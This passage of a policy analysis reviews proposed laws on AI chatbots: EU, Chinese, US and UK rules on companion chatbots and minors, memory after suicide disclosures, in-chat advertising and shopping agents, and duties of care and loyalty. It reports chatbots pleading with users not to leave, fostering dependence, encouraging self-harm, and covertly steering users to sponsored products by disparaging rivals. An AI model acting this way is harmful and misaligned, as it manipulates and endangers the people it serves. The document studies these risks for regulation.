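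Roeingh gives the example of a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, promises always to be there, and encourages them to return when they feel misunderstood. Each message might pass inspection on its own, but over months the child could come to rely on the chatbot instead of other people. Article 14 would let an authority assess the whole pattern. The article would probably cover the invented companion if it pleaded every evening with a 14-year-old user. An adult would have to rely on the off switch in the proposed Digital Fairness Act.

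Article 14 doesn't expressly mention how companies train their models. Roeingh considers this a potential gap because training can produce the behaviour the article targets. The gap may be small in practice because a company must avoid the behaviour whatever its cause. However, an authority might have trouble using the article to demand a change to the training itself.

Companies would have to assess these risks before release and monitor them afterwards. Tests before release can show whether a chatbot pleads, flatters or calls itself irreplaceable. They are much less likely to show dependence, which takes weeks or months to develop. Monitoring could detect it, but the proposal exempts micro and small enterprises from monitoring. The exemption saves start-ups some money, but a companion app with ten employees can have a million users. An exemption based on the number of young users would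 make more sense.

The proposal would also bar social networks, video platforms and games from automatically switching on a built-in companion for minors, displaying it prominently to them or encouraging them to use it, and would require an easy way to opt out. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that platforms already have a general duty to keep minors safe under Article 28 of the Digital Services Act. Most stand-alone chatbots aren't platforms under that law, so Article 14 would fill a larger gap for them.

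The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports putting companions and general chatbots under one set of rules. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, wants clearer definitions and independent verification of the protections. The Parliament and the Council can both still change the text. The public could comment until 26 November, and the Commission will send them a summary of the responses (European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*).

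### The child who mentioned suicide yesterday

Article 14 would also, by default, prevent a chatbot from using information from a minor's earlier conversations, or any analysis of them, in later ones. The Commission reasons that lasting memory lets a system collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Such memory also makes the chatbot seem like someone who knows the child. The rule would not apply where reusing the information is necessary for safety.

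Suppose a 13-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been thinking about suicide, and it refers her to a helpline. On Tuesday she opens a new conversation and asks for help with a letter telling her best friend how much the friendship has meant to her. A chatbot that remembered Monday's conversation would have good reason to ask whether she was safe, but one without that memory would treat the request as ordinary and write the letter.

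The exception lets the chatbot remember, but the company must decide how much. It could keep the whole conversation, including what the girl said about her mother and a boy in her class, or only a dated note that she had mentioned suicide. The note would be enough to prompt the question on Tuesday, so it is hard to see why keeping the rest would be "necessary".

Even the note requires software to check every conversation for signs of danger, and the software will make mistakes. Suppose 100,000 children use a chatbot in a week and 1,000 of them disclose suicidal thoughts. If the software detects 90% of those disclosures and wrongly flags 2% of the other children, it will flag 900 children correctly and 1,980 by mistake. Some of those wrongly flagged will be writing essays about *Romeo and Juliet*. Such mistakes are tolerable if a flag leads to one gentle question the next day, but much less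 so if the company telephones the child's parents.

How the chatbot uses the note also matters. "Yesterday you mentioned suicide. Are you safe right now?" is a safety check. "I was so worried about you all night" uses the same memory to build attachment, but a company could defend it as a safety check too. The final law, or guidance on it, should limit how companies may use the information and how long they may keep it. A month might be reasonable for the note, restarting if the girl mentions suicide again.

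Remembering what a user said earlier helps only if the chatbot then responds well. JCOTS cites a study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported serious psychological harm after long use of chatbots. When they disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56.4% of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%. These 19 people aren't typical users, and chatbots would probably respond better in a random sample. Another study tested responses to adolescents' mental health emergencies. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, but companion chatbots did so only 22.2% of the time.

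The limit on memory has drawbacks even when nobody is in danger. A boy who uses a chatbot for help with maths would have to tell it again each week that he is dyslexic and struggles with fractions. Because the limit applies "by default", someone could presumably turn memory on, and the law should specify whether that is the child or a parent. JCOTS suggests a similar default for minors in Virginia, which parents could loosen. Companies could also avoid the limit by keeping one conversation open for months, unless the law defines when a conversation ends.

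None of the trials described earlier varied memory alone, so nobody knows how much attachment a limit on memory would prevent. It would do little about the hints chatbots drop when users say goodbye, which don't depend on a long acquaintance, but it might well weaken a friendship that had lasted a year.

### China's duty to detect dependence

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft takes almost the opposite approach to memory, though the final text may differ.

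Under the draft, companies may not make it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control them psychologically or induce dependence. They must be able to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and intervene when they find extreme emotions or addiction. After two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user to take a break, an hour sooner than New York's reminder. If a user talks explicitly about suicide, a staff member must take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship.

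The draft also protects adults. A companion must offer an easy way out, may not obstruct users who want to leave, and must stop promptly when they ask by button or keyword. The invented companion answers "I have to go" with a plea, so it would probably break this rule whatever the user's age. An authority could verify a violation from a single transcript, without estimating anyone's dependence.

The duty to detect dependence requires much more information. To assess how dependent a user has become, a company needs to analyse months of intimate conversation, looking at how often he talks to the chatbot, at what hours, and whether he has stopped mentioning his friends. The draft tells companies to protect privacy while they do this, but a company can't measure a change in someone's emotional life without keeping some record of it. In China the state also has broad powers to demand data from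 companies. A European company that followed Article 14 would have trouble monitoring minors this way unless monitoring for dependence counted as necessary for safety.

Human intervention is also expensive. If an app has ten million weekly users and one in a thousand explicitly mentions suicide in a given week, staff would have to take over about 1,400 conversations a day. Some would be emergencies in which a trained person could save a life, but others would be jokes, song lyrics or fiction. Users might also stop confiding in the chatbot if they learned that a stranger could join the conversation.

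### Keeping minors off companions

According to JCOTS, the GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would prohibit minors from using AI companions and require every user to have an age-verified account. These rules would avoid the need to measure dependence. The bill would also ban chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or encourage them towards suicide or violence. JCOTS listed the bill as introduced, but the text published by Congress shows that the Senate Judiciary Committee has since reported it to the full Senate, after striking out the original definitions.

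The ban's effect depends on how it defines "AI companion." If the term includes any chatbot that can hold a sympathetic conversation, the ban could take away a homework helper that millions of teenagers use. If it covers only products designed for friendship, teenagers can confide in a general-purpose chatbot instead, as many already do. The ban would also require adults to prove their age, which raises privacy problems.

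The House of Representatives has passed a milder bill with the same name, the KIDS Act. It would require chatbots to tell minors that they aren't human, offer crisis resources and suggest a break after three hours, but it would not restrict simulated friendship. JCOTS found that Congress had not enacted a chatbot law by August 2026.

Australia's online safety codes apply to companion chatbots, but mainly restrict content. Since March 2026, they have required services to prevent children from seeing sexually explicit material and material that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. The riskiest services must also check users' ages. A companion chatbot that avoids this material could still plead with a child not to end a conversation.

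The British government has announced an age limit for chatbots designed for sexual role-play and plans to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s on other chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* points out that nobody has yet defined the term. Critics cited by the law firm CMS say a ban aimed at sexual or romantic chatbots may miss general companion apps that foster dependence.

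Some companies have adopted limits voluntarily. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors in 2025. Google says its safeguards prevent its chatbot from simulating intimacy with minors, expressing personal needs or acting as a companion. Lawmakers can reasonably conclude from this that such restrictions are technically possible, but not that they work reliably. The recent lawsuit over a 13-year-old's use of Gemini may provide some evidence about their reliability.

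### Telling dependence from attachment

A company's early usage records may not show which users will become dependent on a companion chatbot. For example, two 16-year-olds who have each moved to a new town might talk to a companion for 40 minutes every night, and their records could look the same in the first month. After three months, one might have joined a drama club and cut back to using the app only on Sundays. The other might have become dependent on it, stopped answering her old friends' messages, and twice tried to delete the app.

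Time spent is therefore a poor test by itself. Failed attempts to quit are better evidence, but they appear late. The company also can't tell whether a user sees friends unless she mentions it. Interviews with users and experiments could fill some of the gap. JCOTS cites a study in which researchers assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to interact with AI under different conditions. Those who received uncritical affirmation found later human interactions more effortful and were less satisfied with their social lives. This suggests that constant agreement can displace other relationships even if the chatbot never says it is lonely. Of the laws discussed here, only Washington's names excessive praise as a technique.

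Attachment alone shouldn't count against a chatbot. People grow attached to horses, novelists and radio presenters, and few of those attachments need regulating. A patient may depend heavily on a therapist for a year, but a good therapist works to make the sessions unnecessary. A companion chatbot that encourages a shy boy to try the chess club, and doesn't try to draw him back when he stops using it, could leave him better off even if he became very fond of it.

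This suggests judging chatbots mainly by how they treat the user's independence. Roeingh says the grey area begins at similar points, such as when a chatbot acts upset that the child is leaving, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. The laws differ in how directly they address such conduct.

| | What triggers the rule | Who is protected | Would it cover the plea to stay? |
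| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington's HB 2225 | A manipulative technique, with eight examples | Known minors and users of chatbots directed at minors | Yes, for those users, at least the show of loneliness |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | A simulated relationship likely to create dependence | Minors | Probably, if repeated |
| China's draft measures | Obstructing an exit, or signs of dependence in the user | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | Probably |
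| US GUARD Act | A minor's use of an AI companion | Minors | Only by keeping minors off the app |

A list of behaviours is the easiest of these to enforce, because inspectors can look for them in transcripts and companies can test for them before release. But a company can replace the listed behaviours with others. The EU's test is harder to apply but could cover new tactics, as well as messages that look harmless individually but have a cumulative effect over months. Lawmakers could combine the two by listing behaviours presumed likely to create dependence, so that companies know what to remove first, and letting authorities prove that other behaviours are also likely to do so.

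### Whether the rule should depend on age

In November 2025 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on protecting minors online by 483 votes to 82, with 86 abstentions (European Parliament's *Protection of minors online* (2025)). The committee's version proposed a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without parental consent (European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*). A report for the Commission later recommended that children under 13 not have unsupervised access to companions (MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026)). The KIDS Act treats chatbots differently from social media, relying on safer design instead of a similar age limit.

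Supervision works only if parents know what their children are doing. Galissaire reports that 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Of the users that age, 14% said they confided in it.

ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) nevertheless argues that one-sided attachments are a matter for parents first. The think tank prefers good parental controls to bans or sweeping age limits, because children and families differ. This argument is strong when the question is how long a 15-year-old may chat or whether her chatbot may remember her, but weaker when a chatbot tells her to keep secrets from her parents, since few families would want to allow that. People JCOTS consulted also said that some existing controls don't work well for parents, who have to manage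 different ones for every product.

The scientific case for treating all minors differently from all adults is weaker than the laws might lead one to think. Most of the experiments on manipulation and dependence involved adults. Children's judgement is still developing, which is a good reason for caution, but a 10-year-old differs more from a 17-year-old than a 17-year-old does from an 18-year-old. Washington's law bars chatbots from begging minors to stay, but allows them to do this to users who are 18 or older.

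The age limit makes more sense for some behaviours than for others. Many adults want a companion that is romantic or remembers them, and a ban would take that away, but hardly anyone wants a chatbot that makes them feel guilty for saying goodbye. JCOTS therefore suggests a "friction-free exit" for all users, while keeping intimate features off by default for minors. Adults who enjoy a clingy character could ask for one.

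## Advertising and sales inside chatbot conversations

OpenAI began showing advertisements to some American ChatGPT users on 9 February 2026, and by late October it was selling them in 89 countries. Each advertisement appears in a labelled box, and existing law can treat it much like a banner on a website. A chatbot that sells in its own words is harder to regulate. In the largest experiment described here, 61% of people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot promoted it, and a "Sponsored" label made little difference.

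### How a paid message gets in

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to recommend a suitcase. A luggage brand could pay for a labelled box below the answer or for a place among the recommended suitcases. It could also pay the company running the chatbot to slant the model's instructions so that every answer about luggage praises the brand and casts doubt on its rivals.

Targeting can make any of these more effective. If the man mentioned last week that he was leaving his wife, the company could use that to choose which advertisement he sees, even if the brand never learns why he saw it.

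### What OpenAI and its rivals do

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that advertisements don't influence answers and that advertisers can't see conversations, only totals such as the number of clicks. The company says it doesn't show advertisements to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. At launch, it also barred advertisements near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. People on the more expensive plans see no advertisements, and people on the free plan can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

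The conversation affects which ads ChatGPT shows, although advertisers' money isn't supposed to affect its answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a language model interprets the chat and selects candidate ads. The system can also use past chats if the user has left personalisation on. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, explains that an auction then weighs each bid by relevance, and suggests bidding $3 to $5 per click.

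The limits on sensitive topics depend on how OpenAI defines those topics. In October the company said its safeguards help keep advertisements out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The same announcement presented WeightWatchers as a success, with each new customer costing 15.3% less than through paid search. The WeightWatchers advertisements could have appeared beside recipes without breaking OpenAI's rule about health, but someone asking for low-calorie recipes may have an eating disorder that they haven't mentioned.

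OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September, announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let people chat with a business's agent after clicking its advertisement. Users choose to enter this conversation, so the advertising isn't disguised. However, The Next Web (2026) warned in April that conversational advertisements could blur the line between commercial and ordinary content more effectively than anything Google or Meta had tried.

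Google has put advertisements in its search engine's AI answers since 2024. Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in December 2025, though it said it would leave out subjects such as religion and health. The label on an Instagram advertisement shows that somebody paid for it, but not that a chatbot conversation led to it.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertising, with no sponsored links beside its answers and no advertiser influence on them. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so it gives up less revenue by making this promise than OpenAI would.

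### What advertising pays for

The main argument for advertising is that it lets people use good AI without paying. When announcing the advertising plan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that many people want to use a lot of AI without paying for it (The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*). About one in twelve ChatGPT users pays. If the free plan disappeared, a student in Lagos would probably lose more than an office worker in London whose employer pays for a subscription.

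So far, though, advertising has contributed little per user. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on 31 August that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is at most about $1 per user per year, although many of those users lived in countries where advertisements had just launched or hadn't launched yet. Subscribers and investors had covered the cost of free access for more than three years before ChatGPT showed its first advertisement.

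The argument could become stronger as revenue grows. The Next Web reported an annual rate of $100 million in April, so the rate rose tenfold in under five months. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported in October that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. Investors won't cover the cost of free users forever, and advertising could eventually pay for a much better free service than OpenAI would otherwise offer.

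But OpenAI will be more tempted to weaken its promises as its advertising revenue grows. Goutbeek compares its assurances with Facebook's early promises of user control, which weakened as Facebook's commercial incentives grew. He also cites research in which empathetic replies made people more willing to share personal information, which is valuable for targeting ads. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise of independent answers and still profit from training ChatGPT to encourage people to share more about themselves.

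OpenAI reported in March that advertising had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads. This is mildly reassuring about ads in labelled boxes, but the company chose the measures and didn't publish the data. The need to fund free access is a much better argument for labelled ads than for hidden persuasion, which would make money from the same users by misleading them.

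### When the chatbot does the selling

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

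Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. The detection score in the table is the average share of correct guesses per participant, with people who noticed nothing scored as zero.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
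| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The conversation itself made little difference. When the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, people chose them about as often as on the search page. The large increase came from instructing the models to persuade, and all five were about equally effective at it.

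The warning and labels reduced the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. The margin of error allows for a reduction of about 12 points, so we can't conclude that labels are useless. But even that would have left the chatbot far more persuasive than the search page. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made it less persuasive, mainly because it had to be more restrained. It still got almost twice as many people to choose a sponsored book as the search page did, and only 14.6% of them reported noticing any bias.

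The models did much of their selling by making other books sound less appealing. They added caveats to those books or described them flatly, and both tactics were more strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book than any kind of praise was. The study didn't assign these tactics at random, so the association may not be causal. In the openly persuasive conversations, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The models rarely fabricated information outright.

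Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups, and Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. The evidence for this is limited, because most people in every group preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so they probably didn't care much which book they got. People choosing a mortgage might be harder to persuade, but a bad choice would also cost them more.

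After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, but by only 1 point in the search group. Some people evidently minded what the chatbot had done. A company caught using a chatbot this way could lose customers' trust, but few participants noticed on their own.

Users may be able to defend themselves against sponsored recommendations by asking the chatbot for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested whether twelve models obey instructions to steer people towards sponsored products, and found that this short request stops the steering. A table makes it harder to praise one product at length and neglect the others. But users have no reason to try this defence unless they suspect a sales pitch.

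A chatbot can also steer people by choosing what to ask them, just as a human salesman can ask a customer about style but not about price. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a simulated shopping agent asked one question before another model chose a product. The model chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases after a neutral question and in 28 after a question designed to favour the sponsor. In all 12 additional cases, a different product would have suited the shopper better. No real shoppers took part, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people.

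### Rules on disguised advertising

An unlabelled paid recommendation is probably already illegal in both the EU and the United States. The EU's blacklist of unfair practices includes paid promotion that passes as editorial content, and search results that hide paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. Even if a message fits neither entry, hiding its commercial purpose can be a misleading omission under EU law. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would carry over the blacklist.

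In the United States, the FTC treats an advertisement as deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers into thinking it is independent advice. The book experiment suggests how the agency could prove deception. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, which indicates that the rest were misled. The large shift in their choices shows that being misled affected their decisions.

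These rules are harder to apply when the company labels the product but the chatbot keeps promoting it. The user can see from the label that the suitcase is sponsored, but not that the chatbot has described its rivals unfairly. The label may also scroll out of sight. Ten messages later, the chatbot might say "I'd still go with the first one", and the user may have forgotten that somebody paid for its placement.

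Article 11 of the Digital Fairness Act would require influencers to disclose their commercial intent in every communication, using the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration" (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog). A similar rule for chatbots would require a new label each time they returned to a sponsored product. This would fix the problem of forgotten labels, but the results for labelled books suggest that many people would still be persuaded.

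The EU's Digital Services Act has more detailed rules, but its article on labelling advertisements covers only online platforms. Regulators have disagreed over whether chatbots come under the Act at all. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, Italy's communications regulator regarded DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI as AI-powered search engines under the Act. The country's competition authority disagreed because their search functions were optional. The Commission later designated ChatGPT as a search engine, but this doesn't bring it under the labelling article.

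None of these rules would stop the invented companion from pleading with its user to stay, even if the app earned advertising revenue during the extra twenty minutes. If the companion told her they could talk all night once she upgraded, it would be promoting its own company's product. Most adults would recognise that as a sales pitch, so the rules on disguised advertising would add little protection.

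### Separating advertising from answers and confidences

Salvi and colleagues suggest that companies might have to separate recommendations from commercial objectives, submit to independent audits of their chatbots' instructions, or avoid certain persuasive techniques. Separation looks the most promising, and their results support it, since neutral descriptions of sponsored books had little effect on people's choices. OpenAI says it already separates recommendations from commercial objectives, so a law would mainly stop it from reversing that policy and bind competitors that haven't made the same promise.

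Targeting needs a different rule, because a company can use what a user confides to choose an advertisement without changing the chatbot's answer. Article 12 of the Digital Fairness Act would ban advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. It would also ban profiling-based advertisements when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Companies wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out who is a minor, so the second ban would have little effect on a company that never asks its chatbot's users their ages.

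Much of what people confide in chatbots wouldn't count as sensitive data. Depression would, but debt, divorce and loneliness might not. A lender could therefore target ads at someone because she told a chatbot that she couldn't pay the rent. Article 13 would forbid personalised prices that are likely to harm someone the trader knows is vulnerable, but Article 12 has no similar rule for advertisements.

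Goutbeek would go further and restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. He quotes a former OpenAI researcher who warned that advertising based on what people confide creates "potential for manipulation that we do not have the tools to understand". Such a restriction is difficult to design because many people use the same product for both therapy and spreadsheet work. Banning advertisements from all of ChatGPT would remove the funding for free use, while banning them only from emotional conversations would require software to recognise them.

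That software would make mistakes. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, 2% of them are emotional, and the software recognises 95% of those. Advertisements could still appear in 100,000 emotional conversations a day. A law could reduce the harm by also forbidding companies to use earlier conversations to target advertisements unless the user has opted in. An advertisement for suitcases would then depend on the man's question about luggage and not on last week's conversation about his marriage.

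### Agents that shop for consumers

Articles 26 and 27 of the Digital Fairness Act would regulate software that makes purchases for consumers. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, by Dolejš, explains that they cover any system capable of deciding and acting with legal effect without human intervention. The definition doesn't depend on the AI Act's definition of AI, so it may include simple tools that follow fixed rules. The definition also applies when the user approves every purchase.

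On first use, the consumer would have to choose how much freedom to give the agent:

- The consumer confirms every contract.
- The consumer confirms only some contracts, using criteria such as a maximum price.
- The agent makes contracts without asking.

The company would have to confirm this choice in a form the consumer can keep, and let the consumer change it at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to give the consumer basic information such as the price and the seller's identity.

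These controls make expensive surprises less likely, but they don't ensure that the agent acts in the traveller's interest. If a traveller sets a maximum of €200 for a hotel, an agent that earns commission still has an incentive to find one for €199. Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission cites, says the proposal's duty to disclose information is meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents". Disclosing the commission would help a traveller who reads the disclosure before approving the booking, but it would help much less if the traveller has told the agent to book without asking.

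According to Tamim's *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (2025), Busch urged the Commission that year not to assume that a human makes every purchase. Disclosure rules depend heavily on that assumption, because they protect people by giving them information to read before they buy. An agent could read the disclosure instead, but an agent that earns a commission on the sale has no incentive to act on it.

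A disclosure duty also doesn't oblige the agent to find the best deal. In June 2026 the US senator Mark Warner proposed that AI agents should act like fiduciaries and that a federal registry should list trusted ones (CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put the client's interests first. Under a strict version of that duty, the agent couldn't choose the €199 hotel for its commission if a €140 hotel suited the traveller just as well, unless the traveller knew about the commission and agreed.

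## Duties of care and loyalty, and liability for harmful design

A law can impose a general duty on chatbot companies and let them decide how to meet it, instead of listing forbidden features. The two main candidates are a duty of care, which covers foreseeable harm, and a duty of loyalty, which governs whose interests come first. American courts are already deciding how far a duty of care extends to chatbots, in 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI and several separate ones. The duty of loyalty exists mainly in law journals and proposed legislation.

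A general duty can take account of circumstances that a list of banned practices can't. For example, a law that banned chatbots from discouraging users who want to leave would stop a companion chatbot from pleading with a woman who says "I have to go". Read literally, it would also stop a chatbot from asking a suicidal user to keep talking until she has called a friend, which might save her life. A general duty could prohibit the first plea, which serves the company, and allow the second, even if the wording were almost the same. However, companies can't be sure what a general duty requires until a court or regulator has applied it.

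### Treating companies like doctors

The best-known argument for a duty of loyalty comes from Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor. In 2014 he proposed that the law treat some online companies as "information fiduciaries", an idea he developed further in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2015). He uses the term for a person or business whose relationship with someone creates special duties about the information it obtains from them (Haupt, 2020, *Platforms as Trustees*). Doctors and lawyers already have such duties, which require them to be competent, keep secrets and not use what they learn against their patients or clients.

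Balkin extends these duties to digital companies because people depend on the companies and are vulnerable to them. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, Balkin (2020) argues that companies use personal data to predict and control what people do, and sell others access to those people.

The most influential criticism was *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Pozen and Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC. *Symposium*, a shorter account of the article, uses Facebook to illustrate the problems. Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Its paying customers are advertisers, so it has little economic reason to put users first, and Balkin had ruled out dismantling its advertising model. Facebook also doesn't offer professional judgement as a doctor does, and most of its users don't understand how it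 uses their data.

Khan and Pozen worry that lawmakers would adopt a duty of loyalty and then neglect stronger reforms. They think much of the harm comes from Facebook's business model and market dominance, and that requiring the company to handle data loyally would leave both in place.

Balkin replied that the duty is fully consistent with managers' duties to shareholders but would still transform business models. These claims are compatible because directors must pursue profit within the law. A carmaker's shareholders can't make it leave out legally required brakes to save money. Similarly, if a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to obey it even if profits fell. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) also defends the model. A summary published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance says that Khan and Pozen significantly overstate the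 threat from corporate law.

The objection about incentives is harder to answer. A company that earns more when users stay longer will interpret "loyalty" as narrowly as it can, and a regulator will have to detect when that interpretation is too narrow.

The comparison with doctors suits chatbots better than it suits Facebook. People ask a chatbot about a lump, a divorce or a debt, and it answers them individually. They often have to tell it private things to get useful advice. But a chatbot is only sometimes in a doctor's position. The same chatbot may help someone with a spreadsheet and later with their marriage, and it would be strange to impose the same duties on both conversations.

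Legislatures would probably have to create the duty. According to the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, written during the debate over Khan and Pozen's article, no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary under judge-made law.

### Loyalty as a rule about design

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, two American privacy scholars, proposed a version of the duty that is easier to apply to chatbots. In a 2021 article, they argued that companies shouldn't design digital tools or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. Because this duty covers product design as well as the handling of users' data, it could apply to a chatbot's plea that uses no personal information.

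Richards and Hartzog later suggested pairing the general duty with more specific rules for areas such as persuasion and personalisation. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* lists both among the main contributors to this literature, which also has critics.

The main difficulty is determining a user's "best interests." The woman in the invented example has said that she wants to leave, so a duty of loyalty would presumably require the chatbot to let her. But if she had asked for a clingy character because she enjoys the drama, respecting her choice and protecting her sleep would require different replies. A company that takes its duty too seriously might also nag adults about sleep. The duty would be more workable if it mainly forbade companies to profit at users' expense, rather than requiring them to decide what is good for each user.

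### Two answers to the same goodbye

The duties of care and loyalty can lead to different conclusions about the plea to stay. A common way to judge reasonable care is to compare the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of harm, $P$, multiplied by the size of that harm, $L$, as the American judge Learned Hand did in 1947. By this test, a company is careless if it omits a precaution when $B < P \times L$.

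Suppose, using invented numbers, that removing the plea would cost the company $300,000 a year in cancelled subscriptions. If the plea only makes people chat for another minute, the harm is close to zero and keeping the plea isn't careless. If nightly pleas gave ten users a year serious health problems that cost each of them $50,000, the expected harm would be $500,000 a year, which exceeds the $300,000, so the company should remove the plea. A court might also decide that losing money earned by pressuring people doesn't count as a burden. The case against the plea would then be much easier to make.

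The experiments on goodbyes didn't measure effects on health, so these numbers are still unknown. A duty of care would therefore be unlikely to stop a chatbot from pleading with an adult not to leave.

Under a duty of loyalty, a court would ask whose interests the plea serves. She wanted to go, and the company designed or trained its product to keep her there for its own benefit, which looks disloyal even if she came to no harm. Traditional fiduciary law can make a disloyal trustee hand over the profit even when the beneficiary has lost nothing. But the profit from twenty minutes of chat is tiny, and could be negative after computing costs. An order to remove the plea would do more good than damages would.

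A company can also be loyal to its users but careless. If its chatbot misreads a plan for suicide as song lyrics, the error serves no commercial motive, but the company may have tested the chatbot badly. A duty of loyalty alone would not cover that failure. Fraser and colleagues propose a duty for companion chatbots that combines care and loyalty. They argue that companies should owe this duty because they profit from people who rely on them.

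### Three ways to write the duty

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) gives the text of a model law that EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay wrote for states to copy. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 is already in force but covers only some chatbots.

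| | People-First Chatbot Bill | AI LEAD Act | UK Online Safety Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | Ensure that using the chatbot doesn't cause injury | Design AI products with reasonable care and warn of their dangers | Assess and reduce risks from illegal content and content harmful to children |
| Standard | Liability for injury even if the company took all reasonable care | Mostly reasonable care, with strict liability for some defects | Proportionate measures, which the regulator's codes spell out |
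| Enforcer | Attorneys general, district attorneys and municipalities; users for some violations | The US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people | Ofcom, the communications regulator |
| Status | Introduced in several states and in Congress | Introduced in the Senate | In force; the government promised in February 2026 to extend it to more chatbots |
| Plea to an adult | Only if it caused an injury | Only if it caused harm | No |

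The People-First bill goes furthest. Under ordinary strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, but Section 7 of the bill doesn't mention a defect. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a sensible exercise plan, follows it and tears a ligament that no doctor knew was weak. The company might be liable even though the plan was good. A court could avoid this result by interpreting "caused" narrowly, but legislators would do better to require a defect.

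The bill is weaker on design. Winters and colleagues say it protects users of all ages. Companies would have to assess all users' risk of emotional dependence and publish information about it every quarter, but they would have to disable risky features only for users they know, or should know, are under 18. In the invented example, the company would have to remove the plea for a 15-year-old user if it created an unreasonable risk of dependence. If the user were an adult, she or an attorney general would need to show an injury.

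Users could collect $5,000 per violation of the bill's privacy rules, but the bill sets no fixed amount for injuries. Someone who was injured would probably sue under ordinary product liability law, because the bill classifies chatbots as products.

According to EPIC, the model bill was first introduced in Vermont. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version, the People-First Chatbot Act, on 9 July 2026, and EPIC (2026) welcomed it.

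The AI LEAD Act stays closer to existing law. It would let people sue under federal law over harmful AI products and settle the dispute over whether software counts as a product. Its definition of harm includes emotional distress and some distortions of behaviour that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The invented plea probably wouldn't meet that standard, but a chatbot isolating someone from her family might.

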